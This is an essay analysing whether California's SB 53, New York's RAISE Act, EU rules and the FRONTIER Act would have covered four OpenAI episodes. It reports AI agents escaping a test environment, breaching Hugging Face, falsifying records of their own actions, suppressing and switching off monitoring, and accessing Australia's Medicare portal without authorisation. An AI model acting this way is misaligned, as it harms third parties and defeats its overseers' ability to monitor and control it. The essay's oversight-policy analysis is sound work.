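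On 3 December, the Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, became the last lawmaker to approve adding the three chip bills to the defense package, according to anonymous sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so the chip provisions were unconfirmed. Eastland's article mentions no safety duties for labs. The version the House passed in July included AI incident reporting, but only for systems the Defense Department develops or uses, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. Lieu said on 9 November that Congress could still pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the session ended. On 26 November it was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast.

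## Testing each law against the episodes

A lawmaker can test a law by applying its text to a past episode as if it had been in force. The lawmaker first checks whether the law covers the company and the model, then whether the event meets the law's definitions, and then what the company would have had to do and by when. The last step is to judge whether any of that would have changed what happened.

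The table applies four sets of rules to four episodes at OpenAI. California's SB 53 and the EU's reporting duties were in force in mid-2026, so the last two episodes are partly real tests. New York's RAISE Act starts in January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress.

| Episode | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
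| Exit agreements, 2024 | Bans part of them | Not covered | May help staff in the EU | Not covered |
| Breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not reportable, according to state officials | Probably not reportable | Possibly reportable within five days | Reportable within 72 hours |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal, June 2026 | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Possibly reportable within five days | Probably reportable within 72 hours |

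### The dismissal of Sam Altman

SB 53 would probably not have covered OpenAI in November 2023. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was trained with about a fifth of that. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold. GPT-4 would have exceeded the EU's lower threshold.

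Even if all four laws had covered OpenAI, the dismissal would not have been an incident under any of them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces SB 53 in full. Each of that law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" involves a frontier model or its weights, so a chief executive's lack of candor with his board would not qualify, even though the law covers a model that deceives its developer. In the EU, a serious incident must lead "directly or indirectly" to a harm such as a death or serious damage to property. The FRONTIER Act's incidents also concern models.

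SB 53's other duties might have helped the directors a little, because the directors would have received quarterly summaries of anonymous staff reports and Altman would not have seen reports that accused him. But the channel is for dangers linked to catastrophic risk and for breaches of SB 53, so an executive who only thought Altman was misleading the board could not have relied on it. SB 53 fits the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India better. If OpenAI's safety framework had promised approval before any such test, skipping that approval would have broken the law.

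The rules that do apply to boardrooms are outside the AI statutes. In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. They cited new evidence of possible governance failures, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). US securities rules also require a listed company to announce its chief executive's departure within four business days. This requirement now applies to Anthropic, but the company would not have to give its reasons for a dismissal.

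### The exit agreements

SB 53 does better here. A lab may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that "prevents a covered employee from disclosing" a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. OpenAI's lifetime ban on criticism would have broken this rule to the extent that it stopped safety staff from going to the authorities. Because the rule also forbids enforcing such contracts, it should protect people who signed before the law took effect.

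OpenAI could have kept the rest of the agreement, including the ban on staff criticising the company in public or talking to journalists, and the threat to take back their equity if they did. The protection also covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The text does not mention former employees, although OpenAI used these agreements for people who were leaving.

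*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" is too strong, since a safety researcher can now report to the attorney general even if a contract forbids it. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, spoke to the press. SB 53 would not have protected him for that, so the public would still have depended on his willingness to risk his equity.

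The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, as MultiState notes, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap, because no contract could waive the rights it grants. The EU's whistleblower directive also overrides contracts, but it has covered breaches of the AI Act only since August 2026, and an employee in San Francisco would probably get little protection from it.

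### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI is a large developer under SB 53, and the law's reporting duty applies whether or not a lab has released the model. But the episode is hard to fit into the law's definition of an incident. The first kind of incident involves access to a model's weights, which nobody gained. The second requires harm on a catastrophic scale, but Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The third is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", and although OpenAI lost control, nobody was hurt.

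The fourth kind is less clear-cut. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exception for evaluations arguably doesn't apply. METR found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. The deception must also occur in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A lawyer could argue that an autonomous attack on another company by hundreds of agents meets that requirement.

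California officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR published its findings on the falsified records 16 days later. In September the office still defended its position, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly, but the breach was hardly a routine cybersecurity incident.

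New York's law would probably give the same result, because its amended definitions follow California's. The broader definition that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 might have covered the breach because, as Mondaq notes, it could apply to a model acting without a user's request. SB 53 limits three of its four kinds of incident to cases of actual harm, which reduces the number of reports labs have to make but excludes most near misses.

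Whether EU rules cover the attack depends on which model was responsible. The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market, and an internal research model carried out most of the attack. But one of the two models OpenAI originally identified was already public, according to CBS News. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which gives companies five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" after learning of their model's involvement. A regulator could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the released model's part in the attack. The two models are easy to confuse, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mistakenly describes the experimental one as "released".

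The FRONTIER Act is the easiest to test against the episodes. It would require a lab to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if it caused no injury. An emergency order would be harder to justify, because the Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk".

A report in July would not have changed much. The attack began on 9 July and OpenAI publicly announced its responsibility on 21 July, so even if OpenAI had noticed on the first day, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen after the announcement. A report in May, when the agents' unauthorised message boards began, would have been more valuable. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity that month, according to Mission Local. If staff had recognised it as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have given officials a report about two months before the attack.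 But OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only from Hugging Face. If so, it could not have reported it earlier.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed one, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. He had an interest in saying so, as its author and a candidate for Congress at the time. SB 1047's yearly audits might have been more useful than its incident reports, since an auditor could have found weaknesses in the test environment before any agent escaped.

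SB 53 may still apply to the breach because it requires a lab to follow its own framework, which must describe how the lab manages risks from internal use, including "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The California Department of Justice's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If that is true and those policies were part of the framework, OpenAI broke SB 53 even though it had no duty to report the breach.

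### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent accessed the portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days later. That delay would breach every deadline in these laws if the deadlines started running on 18 June. They may have started later, because they depend on when the lab discovered the incident or, in New York, could reasonably believe that one had occurred.

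If OpenAI noticed the access on the day it happened, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 21 June, the EU code's five-day deadline on 23 June and a 15-day deadline on 3 July. If it noticed only on 26 August, the day it published its report on the Hugging Face breach, the deadlines would have been 29 August, 31 August and 10 September, and OpenAI would have met the 15-day deadline on its last day. To determine whether the company was late, a lawmaker therefore needs the date of discovery, which only OpenAI's internal records can establish.

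The wording of the trigger also matters. Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on signing the RAISE Act described a 72-hour deadline that starts when a lab has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A lab could postpone that deadline by not reaching a conclusion. The reasonable-belief test in the final text makes the deadline harder to postpone.

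The access probably would not count as an incident under California or New York law, because neither state's definition covers the theft of personal data or an intrusion into a government system unless it also causes physical injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth kind of incident in California's SB 53 would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the process. Whether the EU code covered the intrusion would depend on whether it was serious enough and whether the model was on the market. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the access as a loss of control.

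None of these laws is designed to warn the victim. A report under SB 53 goes to California's emergency office, which may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments. Australia would have depended on someone in Washington to pass on the news. Data breach laws don't solve this, because they usually require notice from the organisation that held the data, not the one whose software broke in. A bill could require the lab to notify the owner of any system its agents enter, with the same deadline as its report to officials.

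### Evidence that the laws are working

No incident report under SB 53 is public, but labs may still have filed some. The reports are confidential, and the first anonymised totals are due in 2027. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

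A later episode may test the law better than the Hugging Face breach. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This resembles SB 53's fourth kind of incident, since the agents were in ordinary internal use and not in an evaluation. OpenAI would have to report it under the law only if the agents used deception and showed a higher catastrophic risk. The public might then see only an unnamed entry in an annual total.

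Outsiders can check the publication duties more easily. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation is not a legal finding. The law requires a large lab to publish a summary of its assessments no later than the model's release, so outsiders can check whether the summary was on OpenAI's website by then.

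The first page of Bonta's 16 November lawsuit, the main enforcement action so far, cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. He may have preferred them for their remedies. SB 53 provides a fine of up to $1 million per violation, whereas Xinhua reports that the state is asking for restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders to end the practices. Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are much smaller, at up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the two defendants could owe up to $400,000 in total. The sum could be far larger if the court counted one for each customer OpenAI misled.

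The lawsuit also suggests that a reporting law would give the state information that subpoenas had not. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If a law had required companies to report every loss of control, Bonta would not have needed to negotiate over how many there had been.

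No whistleblower case under California's SB 53 appears to be public, though the state's attorney general will begin publishing anonymised information about staff reports in 2027. No EU fine, request for information or whistleblower case under the rules for frontier models appears to be public either, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and its early exchanges with companies may remain confidential. New York's RAISE Act will have no enforcement record until it takes effect. Even then, a company in Hugging Face's position will be unable to sue under it, because the act leaves enforcement to New York's attorney general and gives private parties no right of action, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

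### Laws that fit only the last failure

Legislators who find a gap this way may try to close it with a rule so specific that it misses the next failure. OpenAI's own proposal shows this risk. On 21 August, the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make labs monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's secrets.

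That definition fits the Hugging Face breach almost perfectly, and probably the Medicare portal too. The word "could" extends it to near misses. But it would not cover the message boards inside OpenAI's own systems, the agents that switched off monitoring or a model that copied its own weights to a rented server, because no third party's secrets would be at risk. It would also not cover a model that gave a customer usable instructions for a biological weapon.

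*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a commentary on the blog AI Central, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the remedies proposed after the breach don't address its cause. OpenAI had disabled safety systems for the test, and its agents escaped through an unknown flaw in internal software. Audits and incident reports do not repair a test environment. The complaint is right about reporting but less so about audits, since an auditor reviewing the lab's safeguards for internal models could object to running such a test with those systems off. Detailed engineering rules would address the cause more directly, but they would go out of date fastest.

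Supporters of general reporting duties have a good reply to the first objection. A lab that must report any loss of control, or any failure of an important safeguard, must do so whether the model was hacking, deceiving its developer or doing something nobody had predicted. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still unsure which rules they need, and concludes that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. SB 53 will gather that evidence poorly if its definition of an incident excludes the most informative event of the law's first year.

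OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control suggests that officials could handle the reports from a broader definition for now, even if several labs reported as many. This weakens the usual argument for a narrow definition, which is that trivial reports would overwhelm officials. The number will grow as labs run more agents, so officials would need to sort reports by severity and let labs group minor ones. That is a better way to limit the work than requiring reports only after someone is injured.

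A general duty would not have covered Altman's dismissal or the exit agreements, which need rules on corporate control and contracts. It also depends on what the lab notices, so the most useful part of OpenAI's proposal may be the duty to monitor models during training and testing. That monitoring duty would work better with the FRONTIER Act's broad definition of an incident than with OpenAI's narrow one.
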